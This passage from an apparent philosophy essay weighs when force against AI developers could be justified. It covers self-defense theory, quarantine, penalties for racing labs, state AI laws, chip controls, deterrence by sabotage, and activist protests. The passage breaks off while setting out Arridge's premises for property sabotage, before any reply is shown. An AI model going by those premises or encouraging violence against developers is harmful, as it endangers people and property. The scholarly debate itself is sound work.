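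A delay would be more valuable if governments used it to agree on a ban. Suppose they have a 30 percent chance of agreeing in time, and each extra month adds one percentage point. An attack that gained a month would then raise the chance by one point, but if it also turned people against the cause and this lowered the chance by two points, the attack would make extinction more likely. Yudkowsky thinks violence does reduce public sympathy, so his case depends partly on a claim about public opinion as well as on how easily companies can be replaced.

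The possibility that force would reduce the risk without removing it is a bigger problem for the argument. Yudkowsky thinks that no company knows how to control a superintelligence, so it makes little difference which one gets there first. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and thinks that some companies are much more careful than others can't reason this way, because on that view stopping the most reckless company might reduce the danger. The argument therefore works best for people who are nearly certain of doom, which is slightly odd, since they are the people critics suspect of wanting violence. People with more moderate views need other reasons to reject violence, such as that a small change in the odds can hardly justify a certain killing, and that the killing would probably make matters worse.

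### Evidence from other campaigns

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a post on an online forum, predicts that attacks on developers would backfire in many ways. Frightened executives might hurry to finish their work. Laboratories might cite security as a reason to end outside audits. China's government, whose agreement any treaty would need, might refuse to deal with a movement it associated with violence. Attacks might also hit data centers that serve hospitals. These predictions are plausible, but the post gives no data, and all of them count against violence. Commenters objected that attackers might target equipment rather than people, and that radical environmentalists don't seem to have done much damage to the ordinary climate movement. Another commenter noted that supporters of terrorism were unlikely to join the discussion and correct any mistakes.

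Yudkowsky says that statistics favor nonviolent movements but cites none. The best-known figures come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them attempts to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. Their main explanation was that far more people will join a peaceful campaign. In a 2020 article, *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth reported that both kinds had done worse since 2010, with success rates of 8 percent for violent revolutions and less than 34 percent for nonviolent ones.

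These figures don't prove that violence causes failure. People often take up arms because the government has already crushed peaceful protest, so violent campaigns may have started with worse odds. Many campaigns counted as nonviolent also included some rioting. *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley, 2018) studied 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that riots were associated with political liberalization.

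Commenters on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* added that violent movements that win can write flattering histories of themselves, and that researchers may be reluctant to publish evidence that violence works. One mentioned the American revolutionaries and the founders of the Soviet Union, who both achieved their aims. But Yudkowsky's claim was mainly about countries with functioning police, so it doesn't apply to many successful revolutions.

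Another commenter, who had reviewed research on protests, was 80 percent confident that violent protests don't work and 90 percent confident that peaceful ones do, but only 40 percent confident that violence backfires. This is one person's judgment, but it seems fair, since the evidence that violence doesn't help is better than the evidence that it backfires. Even the evidence that it doesn't help applies only partly to AI, because a revolution has to win in only one country and none of these campaigns was trying to stop a technology everywhere. This difference probably makes violence less likely to work, since a laboratory driven out of one country may move to another.

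### Fighting without hope

Someone might admit that violence would fail and still feel entitled to use it. The encyclopedia retells a case of Daniel Statman's in which Wayne is trapped in a shelter, surrounded by men who have come to kill him. He has enough bullets to shoot one or two of them, but the others will kill him anyway. If force is permissible only when it is necessary to avert a threat, it seems Wayne must put down his gun and wait. Statman thinks this result refutes any theory that implies it.

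Some philosophers say that Wayne can defend his honor or moral status even if he can't save his life. Edmund Flanigan proposes that Wayne's shots are a fitting protest against the wrong, and others appeal to what the attackers deserve. McMahan is not persuaded that liability is part of the justification. He imagines a murderer who has strapped himself to a lever that will send a trolley toward his victim. She can give him a painful electric shock, but it won't make him let go. McMahan asks readers to set aside desert, deterrence and the victim's dignity, and thinks nothing is then left to justify the shock. If the shock still seems permissible to people, he suspects they haven't managed to set those reasons aside.

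*Necessity and Other-Defence* suggests another explanation, which is that Wayne's resistance is futile only because his attackers are determined to keep doing wrong, and their determination shouldn't protect them. The paper contrasts this with excessive force, such as shooting an attacker when a rescuer could have stopped him by breaking his finger, where the force is pointless because of the rescuer and not because of anything the attacker is doing.

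None of this fits an attack on an AI laboratory very well. Stopping an engineer would be futile even if the engineer were willing to stop, because the company would hire someone else. The appeal to honor is also weaker against someone who acts under duress, since A shows less contempt for V than a man who kills for fun. People who feel that a company is treating their lives as worthless can say so without hurting anyone. Wayne has no other hope to spoil, but as long as a law or a treaty is possible, someone who attacks in despair also risks everyone else's chances.

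### Who may defend the public

If a racer is liable, anyone may defend the people it endangers, whether the defender is a victim, a passer-by or a government, within the limits of necessity and proportionality. If the racer isn't liable, because Ferzan is right and its excuse is complete, its victims may have only an agent-relative permission to defend themselves. Officials who protect strangers, like the passer-by with the rifle, can use that permission only if the victims can transfer it to them. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible. If it is, an elected government is an obvious candidate to receive it.

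But in a global catastrophe the officials and their children would die too, so the officials have permissions of their own. They may use public powers to act on these permissions because everybody shares their interest in surviving. A mayor who lives by the river may likewise order a flood wall for the whole town. The rule against using public powers for private ends is for cases where an official's interest conflicts with other people's, as when a judge is asked to hear a case about the judge's own house.

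A drawback of this answer is that people who aren't liable may fight back against anyone who relies on the victim's permission. Officials are better off relying on a lesser-evil justification, which is open to strangers and doesn't depend on whose life is at stake. If the danger to millions of people is great enough, that justification will cover a great deal of force, and less danger is needed to justify milder measures. So the limit on borrowing the victim's permission matters mainly when protecting just a few people would require officials to seriously injure or kill someone who isn't liable. For example, if an experimental AI system endangered two patients and officials could stop it only by shooting a fully excused technician, the officials might not be permitted to shoot, even though the patients would be.

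A government may also have less freedom than a victim to do nothing. V may choose to die rather than shoot A, but a police officer who could safely save V cannot make that choice for V, at least if V wants to be saved.

There is a case for leaving force to the state even if officials have no special moral permission to use it. A government can usually stop a developer with less harm than a private attacker could, and it can hear the company's side first and stop the developer's rivals at the same time. Private people would each act on their own estimate of the danger, and those estimates vary widely. Among thousands of worried people, the first to use violence will usually be one of the most alarmed, and so will probably have overestimated the danger, even if the average estimate is about right. A legislature can also make mistakes, but a law needs majority support, so one member's alarm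 isn't enough to pass it.

If the government does nothing, or is itself racing to build AI, private force might be necessary in the sense that nobody else will act. But it would still have to work, and a company is no harder to replace because the government has failed to act. So the case for reserving violence to the state is strong wherever people can still change the law, but it isn't absolute. If a government abolished elections and jailed its critics in order to build a dangerous system, its opponents could claim to be in Parliament's position. The case is also much weaker against peaceful methods, such as strikes and boycotts, which don't need to frighten anybody.

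### People who refuse protection

Some people want advanced AI built as fast as possible and would rather take the risk than be protected from it. In *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, Jonathan Parry starts with a simpler version of his elevator case. An attacker is sawing through the cable of an elevator with one man inside, and a rescuer could shoot the attacker without harming anyone else. But the man is deeply committed to nonviolence and refuses to be rescued. Parry thinks the rescuer must respect this refusal, just as a doctor must respect a competent patient who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds.

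Seth Lazar objects that a person's life has a value that gives everyone a reason to save it, and that the person can't cancel this value by refusing help. Parry replies that the same is true of the patient, yet a doctor may not force the transfusion. The refusal outweighs or excludes the reason to save the life, even though the life keeps its value.

The right course is harder to determine when several people are in danger and disagree. Suppose five people are in the elevator and four refuse rescue. If a majority had to consent, the rescuer would have to let all five die, including the one who wants to live. Parry finds this unacceptable, as most people would, because a majority has no right to give away somebody else's life. McMahan and Frowe conclude that consent hardly matters in such cases, since rescue is permissible as long as at least one victim doesn't refuse it. Large groups nearly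 always meet this condition, if only because small children can't validly refuse.

Parry thinks they have gone too far. He bases his rule about refused benefits on the idea that people have a power over their own good like the one they have over their property. In his example, a patient named Bob refuses a medicine that comes as a gas. A doctor may not pump the gas into Bob's room to save Bob's life. But if Dave, in the next bed, needs the gas to avoid a lifelong illness, the doctor may perhaps release it, even though Bob will breathe it too. Because Bob refused the medicine, the doctor can't count the benefit to him as a reason to release the gas, but can still count the benefit to Dave.

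This explains why the rescuer may shoot the attacker for the sake of one willing person. The attacker is liable, and saving one life is enough to justify killing him. It also explains why the rescuer may not use the grenade that would kill a bystander when one of the five people refuses, if only saving at least five lives would justify that death.

| People in the elevator | Majority view | Minimal view | Parry's view |
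|---|---|---|---|
| Four of five refuse; only the attacker would die | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| One of five refuses; a bystander would also die | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Nobody refuses; a bystander would also die | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

On Parry's view, consent matters most in AI policy when protecting people would harm others who aren't liable. Suppose that halting a medical model would save 1,000 people from an accident but lead to the deaths of 150 patients, and that the five-to-one ratio applies. The halt is then permissible only if at least 750 of the 1,000 don't refuse protection. If 200 refuse, it may go ahead, but if 300 refuse, it may not. The ratio is probably too strict here, since delaying a treatment is not the same as throwing a grenade. Refusals would seldom matter with extinction because the numbers are so large. A 10 percent risk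 of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and if a third of humanity refused protection, more than 530 million of those deaths would still count.

People who refuse protection keep their other claims. A dying patient who wants AI research to continue can ask us not to count their safety as a reason for the ban, but still to count the cure they would lose. Parry's view seems to allow both requests, because the patient has given up a benefit and not a right against being harmed.

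A refusal also has to be valid. Parry assumes that the man in the elevator is well informed and thinking clearly. Many AI enthusiasts don't refuse protection in his sense, because they don't believe there is any danger. Their opinion may be a reason to re-examine the evidence, but it doesn't show what they would want if the danger were real. Others accept that there is a risk and think the benefits are worth it, and their refusal is more like the patient's. It is hard to feel much sympathy for someone who would let four others fall to make a point, but Parry rejects the objection that people in shared danger owe it to each other not to refuse protection.

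The enthusiasts seem to be a minority, at least in the United States. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the fall of 2025. Sixty-four percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent favored fast development without regulation. The 64 percent includes people who would accept the technology if it were proven safe, so it overstates support for a permanent ban. Earlier that year, Gallup asked a milder question and found that 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9 percent preferred speed.

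These polls are better evidence about whether a law could pass than about whether people may be defended by force. Americans are about 4 percent of the people at risk, and most respondents were probably not thinking about airstrikes or prison. Majority support also doesn't make a ban proportionate. Nor can a majority give up protection on behalf of people who are afraid of AI. If opinion reversed and 80 percent of the public wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, they could refuse protection for themselves but not for the other 20 percent, just as four people in the elevator couldn't refuse it for the fifth.

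## Coercive regulation and sanctions

Governments can quarantine people who may have caught a deadly disease, sometimes for weeks, without having to show that they were careless. If states may do that to people who have done nothing wrong, they can presumably fine or restrict a developer who races under duress, since that developer is doing wrong even if the duress excuses it. The comparison works fairly well for regulation inside a country but less well for sanctions and force between countries, because no government has a health officer's authority over another.

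### Quarantine

In 1907 health officials in New York worked out that Mary Mallon, a cook with no symptoms, had been spreading typhoid in the houses where she worked. They confined her on an island in the East River for nearly three years. They released her in 1910 after she promised to stop cooking, but other work paid less. Five years later, investigators tracing an outbreak at a maternity hospital found her working in its kitchen under a false name. The city confined her again until she died in 1938.

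At first Mallon was an innocent threat. On Thomson's account, a carrier who will infect someone has lost the right not to be stopped. McMahan, Otsuka and Ferzan would say that a carrier who doesn't know about the infection is not liable to anything. They can still accept quarantine as the lesser evil, or say, with Tadros, that it makes people do what they already have a duty to do, since people ought to stay indoors for three weeks if they can avoid killing others that way.

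The lesser-evil argument for quarantine depends heavily on the numbers, because most of the people confined are harmless. Suppose 100 passengers leave a ship, five of them are infected, and each of the five would pass the disease to two people who would die of it. Confining all 100 for three weeks would take away 2,100 days of freedom and save ten lives, or 210 days for each life. Hardly anyone would object to that. If only one passenger in 100,000 were infected, the same policy would require nearly 2,900 years of confinement for each life saved, and officials should look for something milder, such as asking passengers to report a fever.

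A quarantine should also end when the danger ends, let people challenge the evidence against them, and treat like cases alike. In 1900 San Francisco responded to a plague scare by sealing off Chinatown. A federal court ended the quarantine, partly because the city enforced it only against Chinese residents and partly because confining people together made infection more likely. Mallon could also complain of unequal treatment, since New York later identified hundreds of other healthy typhoid carriers and left nearly all of them free. People in quarantine bear a burden for everyone else's sake, so they have a strong claim to food, medical care and lost wages.

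Most of this also applies to AI developers. Officials don't have to prove fault before they stop a danger, so a developer's excuse doesn't prevent them from acting, but they do need evidence, a route of appeal and a rule that treats rivals equally. The claim to compensation for lost income mostly doesn't apply, because a company chose its work and profits from it. The closest parallel to AI regulation is the bargain of 1910, which left Mallon free to do anything except cook. It failed because the city relied on her promise while cooking paid better than the alternatives, and voluntary safety commitments have the same weakness.

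One large difference between the cases is that an AI company that stops may well lose its customers to a rival that doesn't. When the city took Mallon out of the kitchen, nobody else began spreading typhoid as a result.

### A penalty that nobody has to pay

Suppose two AI companies, Alder and Birch, each choose whether to race or hold back. The table gives Alder's payoff first and Birch's second, in units of whatever the companies care about.

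| | Birch holds | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder holds | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Alder races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever Birch does, Alder gets one more unit by racing than by holding. It gets 4 instead of 3 if Birch holds, and 2 instead of 1 if Birch races. The same is true for Birch. So both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose a government takes 1.5 units from any company that races. A lone racer gets 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get by holding. A company that races alongside its rival gets 0.5, which is less than the 1 it would get by holding alone. Each company therefore does best by holding, whatever the other does. Both hold and get 3, and the government never collects the penalty. Any penalty above 1 has this effect.

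By threatening a penalty, the government makes the public safer and leaves each company one unit better off than it was in the race, so neither can complain that it is being made worse off for other people's safety. V has no such option, because V can survive only by making things worse for A, who will lose the child. Like any joint halt, the penalty also removes most of each company's excuse. The threat works only if the companies believe the government would carry it out, so the penalty still has to be one that a government may impose. But a company that defied the law could have avoided the penalty by doing what its rival did.

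The payoffs give Alder two separate motives for racing. Alder loses a unit by holding if Birch races, and the duress plea is about the fear of that loss. But Alder also gains a unit by racing if Birch holds, which is temptation rather than duress. A developer who sincerely says "we would stop if everyone else did" must value racing alone at less than 3, say at 2.5. Such a developer would hold without the threat of a penalty if it had good evidence that its rival was holding too, which inspections could supply. A sincere developer should therefore welcome inspections, and one that resists them gives the public some reason to suspect that it wanted the payoff of 4 from racing alone.

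Real enforcement is imperfect. If inspectors catch only a quarter of the companies that race, the penalty has to exceed 4 to have the same effect. If they also wrongly penalize a tenth of the companies that hold, it has to exceed about 6.7. With a penalty of 7, a company that holds loses an average of 0.7 to wrongful penalties. That leaves it with 2.3, which is still more than the 2 it got from the race.

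The model includes only the companies. An economist might point out that two firms that both profit from doing less look like a cartel, and that their customers may lose from slower progress. The penalty is justified by the danger to the public, which the table leaves out. That danger could justify a penalty even if both companies preferred the race.

### Stopping developers for their own sake

The people who run the companies may benefit from a ban in another way. Brownlee (2019), in *Acting Defensively for the Sake of Our Attacker*, argues that people have reason to stop an attacker partly for the attacker's own sake, because it is bad for a person to become a killer. She begins with a story about the Dalai Lama. When asked what he would do if a man came at him with a gun, he reportedly said he would aim for the knees and comfort the man afterward.

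In one of Brownlee's cases, Bo unjustifiably attacks Ali, who lets him because she wants to die. Ali could have stopped Bo without disabling him. Brownlee thinks she had a duty to do so for Bo's sake, whether or not he was culpable, because he will have to live with what he has done, probably in prison. Other considerations could outweigh this duty. If Ali could stop Bo only by killing or disabling him, doing so for his sake would be morally acceptable but not required.

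The view fits excused attackers well, since people who kill under terrible pressure often hate what they have done, and someone who knocked the gun out of A's hand would spare A that. It fits developers even better, because a developer under a rule that also binds its rivals would give up much less than A, who would keep a clean conscience but lose the child. Altman and Amodei have both looked for ways to slow down with other companies. If they mean it, a legislature that makes everyone slow down is helping them.

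McMahan doubts that saving someone from becoming a wrongdoer is a weighty reason to stop them. He imagines a choice between preventing a murder, in which someone pushes a victim off a cliff, and preventing both an accidental fall from a cliff and a third person's loss of a leg. He thinks it would be perverse to prevent the murder, even though that would save someone from becoming a murderer. Brownlee replies that the murderer's interests count too, but she accepts that saving lives comes first when many are at stake. In a catastrophe, then, concern for the developer adds little to the already strong case for stopping them.

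An engineer's interest in not having killed anyone could matter more when the people in danger refuse protection. Brownlee describes a pacifist, Dawn, who tells a bystander not to save her by killing her attacker. Parry would have the bystander respect this refusal. Brownlee thinks the bystander has good reasons to disregard it, because the attacker has an interest in not killing Dawn, and Dawn can't give up that interest for the attacker. Likewise, an AI enthusiast who would happily accept the risk can't give up the engineer's interest.

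Still, Brownlee confines her argument to sudden crises in which someone is about to kill, and training a model over months is not much like that. A company has no conscience to protect, though its employees have consciences. Governments have also often abused the claim that they are coercing people for their own good, so I would be uneasy about a fine justified only by that claim.

### When a rule binds only one side

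If the penalty reaches Alder but not Birch, which is based abroad, Alder holds while Birch races. Alder gets 1 and Birch gets 4. Alder is worse off than in the unregulated race, and so is any country that depends on its technology. The public may be worse off too. The earlier figures put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if a careful company leads and 20 percent if a reckless one does, so a law that binds only the careful company doubles the danger. Amodei's condition that a pause include China is meant to avoid this outcome.

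The objection to a one-sided rule depends on how the dangers from the two companies combine. If the careful company's lead does nothing to restrain its rival, stopping the careful company still removes one of two dangers, so the rule would make the public safer, though it would cost the company money. That loss is a reason to treat the company leniently, but it does not justify letting it continue.

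The objection is also weak against disclosure duties and much stronger against bans. Reporting an accident within three days takes some staff time and does little for a foreign competitor, while a two-year halt could make a company lose its lead. To address the objection, a government could pass a ban that takes effect only when other countries adopt the same one.

### Current laws and the proposed American ban

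Three U.S. states have gone some way toward treating rival developers alike. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to adopt the same basic template for regulating the most powerful models.

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), in force since January 2026, is near the bottom of the scale of force. Developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is less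 than 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue and unlikely to outweigh the gains from racing.

SB 53 doesn't limit how much danger a company may create. A company breaks the law if it ignores its own plan, but it may weaken the plan as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. This allows decisions like Anthropic's in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause.

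New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers to disclose incidents within 72 hours and lets a new state office make further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the legislature cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that in November the state announced a dedicated enforcement team.

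Illinois's SB 315 has the same maximum penalties as New York's law. It also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, which neither of the other two states does, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, would also have barred large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they filed a disclosure statement. Although this was formally a ban, a company could have complied by filing the statement and paying a fee.

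The European Union has stronger powers. According to an August 2026 report in The Next Web, the European Commission has been able since August 2 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, enough to influence its decision whether to race. Keeping a model off the market is a ban, the third degree on the scale.

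None of these laws depends on an argument from self-defense. Legislatures make restaurants accept inspections and drug companies run trials without first showing that any particular one is liable to defensive harm. People who live under the same laws can fairly expect each other to accept reasonable burdens for safety. An AI company can't skip an audit because a competitor does, just as a restaurant can't skip refrigeration because the one next door does.

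Some lawyers think that states are obliged, not just permitted, to regulate AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, derive the obligation from the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be irreversible. They think the obligation applies if experts generally agree that the risk of extinction is above zero. That threshold seems too low, because almost any powerful technology would meet it, and delaying a medical technology can also lead to deaths. The argument is more convincing if the risk is at least comparable to other dangers that states already guard against.

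A bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 would go much further than any of these laws, but it has not been enacted. As they summarize it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and the agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Offenders could get up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains would require them to dissolve and stop doing business for good. The bill's measures therefore range in force from a ban, through the destruction of property, to long imprisonment, which seriously harms a person.

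Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would ban systems for harm they could do rather than harm they have done. Quarantine also restricts people for harm they could do, and no one can wait for an extinction before acting. The article's objection to the bill's breadth is stronger. The bill would forbid developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can already do this, so by their account the bill would outlaw systems now in use. Its criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

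A government's ordinary authority is enough to justify the ban itself, since governments already forbid private citizens to build nuclear weapons. The penalties need more justification, which is where the arguments about liability and proportionality apply. To imprison someone for up to 20 years over a danger that may never materialize, a government should be able to show that the danger is grave and that the offender bears real responsibility for it. A chief executive who secretly trained a forbidden model would probably bear enough responsibility, but someone who had put a little money into a company whose product turned out to have a listed trait probably wouldn't. Excuses also matter more here, because imprisoning people condemns them as well as stopping them, so a court should ask whether the accused could reasonably have obeyed.

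### Chip controls and people who are not liable

A government can't license or fine a laboratory that operates entirely in another country, so it has to rely on agreements, trade or force. The United States already restricts trade. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, suppliers need licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a note by Morrison Foerster. Chinese labs had been using American-designed chips in overseas data centers without importing them. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost that access completely.

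Refusing to sell something is easier to justify than taking it away, and no foreign company has a right to buy American chips, so a simple export restriction hardly needs a self-defense argument. The argument matters more when a restriction affects people who already depend on the chips, such as the owner of a data center in a third country or a medical researcher who rents time on its machines. These people are not liable, so the wide proportionality limit applies to them. Preventing a real danger to millions of people would probably justify slowing their computing, which is a fairly modest harm.

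A general trade embargo would be much harder to defend. The United Nations embargo on Iraq in the 1990s did great harm to ordinary Iraqis while Saddam Hussein stayed in power. McMahan suggested that civilians who share some responsibility for an unjust war may be liable to small harms from sanctions. But most people in an authoritarian country have no say in its AI policy, and many have never heard of the laboratories.

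The chip rule also comes from a country whose own companies are racing. China can fairly ask why the United States is restraining Chinese models for the world's safety while American companies train larger ones. If the answer is that American companies are more careful, the United States needs evidence of it. The rule also gives Chinese companies no reason to hold back, because it applies however they behave, whereas a company in the two-firm game can escape the penalty by holding back. Offering to lift the rule in return for inspections would give Chinese companies a reason, especially if American companies accepted the same inspections.

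### Threatening to disable a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would probably threaten to disable any rival project that seemed about to produce superintelligence. It proposes turning these threats into a stable system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that such threats are "unilateral and coercive". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that this objection "mistakes self-defense for aggression". In their view, the aggressor is the state that seeks total dominance. A country with sole control of superintelligence could overpower even nuclear-armed rivals, and if it lost control of the system, its allies would be in danger too.

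The RAND description is accurate but doesn't settle the matter, because V's shot at A is also unilateral and coercive. The answer depends on whether the state building the system wrongly endangers others. If it does, its fear that a rival will build one first is at best an excuse, and the people it endangers may resist. But the state making the threat will often have a similar project of its own. It then endangers the other side in the same way, and has helped create the pressure it is responding to. A state that had stopped its own project, or offered to, would have a much better claim to be defending itself.

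Timing is another difficulty. The United Nations Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. When Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, arguing that Iraq would use it to make weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Morally, a defender need not always wait until the last moment, since waiting can remove the only chance to act, but acting early makes mistakes more likely. Rehman and colleagues warn of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge the danger but attribute it to the race, and they propose inspections, talks and a gradual series of milder steps before any serious sabotage. Those proposals fit the necessity condition well, but they don't show that a state may strike on a suspicion when the other side has refused them.

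Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. That line may be hard to identify. Reason reports a November 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of the use of AI in research. This research is not fully autonomous, but it could become so gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja think some vagueness is useful because it makes rivals cautious. But vagueness is also unfair to rivals, who can't avoid a penalty if they don't know what will trigger it.

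Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat would deter anyone, since a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having an enemy disable it. In the two-firm game, suppose Birch is holding, and an attack on Alder's project would only return Alder to the 3 it would have had by holding too. Then Alder gets 3 if the attack succeeds and 4 if it fails, so it loses nothing by racing except the wasted effort. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still push a rival toward less risky methods and make it spend money on protection, and that a rival that refused to negotiate would reveal its intentions. These effects might slow a race down, but they wouldn't give a determined rival much reason to leave it.

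### A treaty backed by force

A treaty could do better on both counts, because it can state the rules in advance and attach penalties, such as lost trade, that leave a country that cheats worse off than one that complies. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without some means of detecting and stopping violations, and they see deterrence as a way to bring about a halt. Yudkowsky would begin with a treaty and accept airstrikes to enforce it, even at some risk of nuclear war.

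A country that has signed such a treaty has given the others a basis for using force against it, since it accepted the inspections, knew the penalties, and gained from everyone else's restraint. To use force against a country that never signed, the others would have to show that its project actually endangers them, or that stopping it is a much lesser evil than letting it continue. That country's excuse of duress would be weak, though, if every other country had verifiably stopped.

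Harm to everyone else is the harder problem. Suppose a strike on a forbidden data center carried a 1 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill a billion people. That amounts to 10 million expected deaths, nearly all of them people who are not liable. With 8 billion people alive, the strike would have to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.125 percentage points to save as many lives as it would be expected to take. If harm to people who are not liable is permissible only when it prevents five times as much harm, the reduction would have to be at least 0.625 points. A strike that stopped the last project in the world might achieve that, but one that delayed one of several projects by a few months probably wouldn't. A government considering a strike would have to rely on its own guesses about the risk of war and the danger from the AI.

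## Civil disobedience, blockades and sabotage

Private citizens can blockade an AI company's offices, though they can't fine it or cut off its supply of chips. On February 22, 2025, members of Stop AI, a small Californian group that wants a permanent worldwide ban on developing AI, chained the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat in front of them until the police came. KQED quoted co-founder Sam Kirchner inviting onlookers to join an "act of civil disobedience", and another member, Guido Reichstadter, claiming a "right of necessity" to stop "an imminent threat to our lives".

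Most philosophers understand civil disobedience as breaking the law to persuade others, whereas people who plead necessity say they broke it to prevent a harm, whether or not they changed anyone's mind. Only prevention needs the self-defense argument, because it overrides the developer's choice instead of trying to influence it. Preventive force can range from blockades to property damage to harming people.

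### Breaking the law to persuade

The political philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of civil disobedience. *Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism* (Manson, 2024) summarizes his account, which defines civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change the law and comes only after legal means have failed. The protesters often announce their plans and submit to arrest, which shows that they accept the legal system as a whole. They appeal to the majority's sense of justice and leave the decision to the majority.

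Later writers have loosened this definition. Kimberley Brownlee keeps the idea that civil disobedience communicates something but allows for minor violence. Candice Delmas also defends "uncivil" disobedience, which resists injustice through acts that are "covert, violent, evasive, or offensive". Arridge (2023) explains in *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?* that Delmas thinks the duties that normally oblige people to obey the law can sometimes oblige them to break it. She also appeals to the duty to rescue people in peril when the rescuer can do so with little sacrifice.

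A developer's excuse makes no difference to a duty of rescue, since a rescuer only needs to know that someone is in danger. But this duty doesn't determine whom the rescuer may harm. The passer-by with the rifle may owe V some help but still needs a reason to think A is liable before shooting A.

Protesters who only want to persuade don't have to show that anyone is liable. Lai and Lim (2023) write in *Environmental Activism and the Fairness of Costs Argument for Uncivil Disobedience* that many philosophers, including Brownlee, recognize a moral right to civil disobedience, which gives sincere protesters some immunity from punishment even when their cause is mistaken. Protecting mistaken protesters is tolerable because civil disobedience can impose only limited burdens on other people. Lai and Lim wouldn't extend the right to cover sabotage, because it would then protect activists who destroyed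 solar farms in the mistaken belief that the panels were an environmental hazard.

That matters a great deal for AI because well-informed people disagree widely about the danger. Someone who greatly overestimates the risk may still have a right to sit in a company's doorway for an afternoon. But a sincere belief in the danger isn't enough to justify wrecking the company's servers; the belief must also be correct.

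Reichstadter has also used a lawful method, the hunger strike. In 2025 he fasted for 30 days outside Anthropic's headquarters, demanding that Amodei meet him, acknowledge the danger of extinction and call for an end to the technology's development. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that Amodei never responded and that Reichstadter stopped when his body "was beginning to shut down". A hunger strike is about as far from force as serious pressure can get, and it achieves nothing if the other side is unmoved. One could call it a kind of blackmail, because it makes someone else feel responsible for whether the striker lives, but the striker threatens nothing that would violate that person's rights, and the only person physically at risk has consented.

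Some AI protests don't concern catastrophe. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office in August 2026 after a two-hour occupation. *AI Safety Protester Jailed* (Khan, 2026) lists their concerns as jobs, water use, political influence and the power of large technology companies. Those may be good reasons to protest, but nobody may use defensive force to stop a company from lobbying or replacing workers, so the students had to rely on persuasion.

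### Arridge's argument for sabotage

Philosophers have developed the argument for prevention most fully in their work on climate sabotage, which means destroying property to protect the environment. Arridge sets it out in five premises.

1. Runaway climate change will severely harm many present and future people.
2. Certain agents, such as oil companies, culpably and wrongly do things that contribute enormously to climate change.
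3. Those who culpably and wrongly harm others make themselves liable to defensive harm, if it is effective and proportionate.
4. Victims, and people acting for them, have a *pro tanto* permission to inflict such harm, meaning a permission that stronger reasons can override.
5. Sabotage can be an effective and proportionate way to stop or slow the harmful activity.

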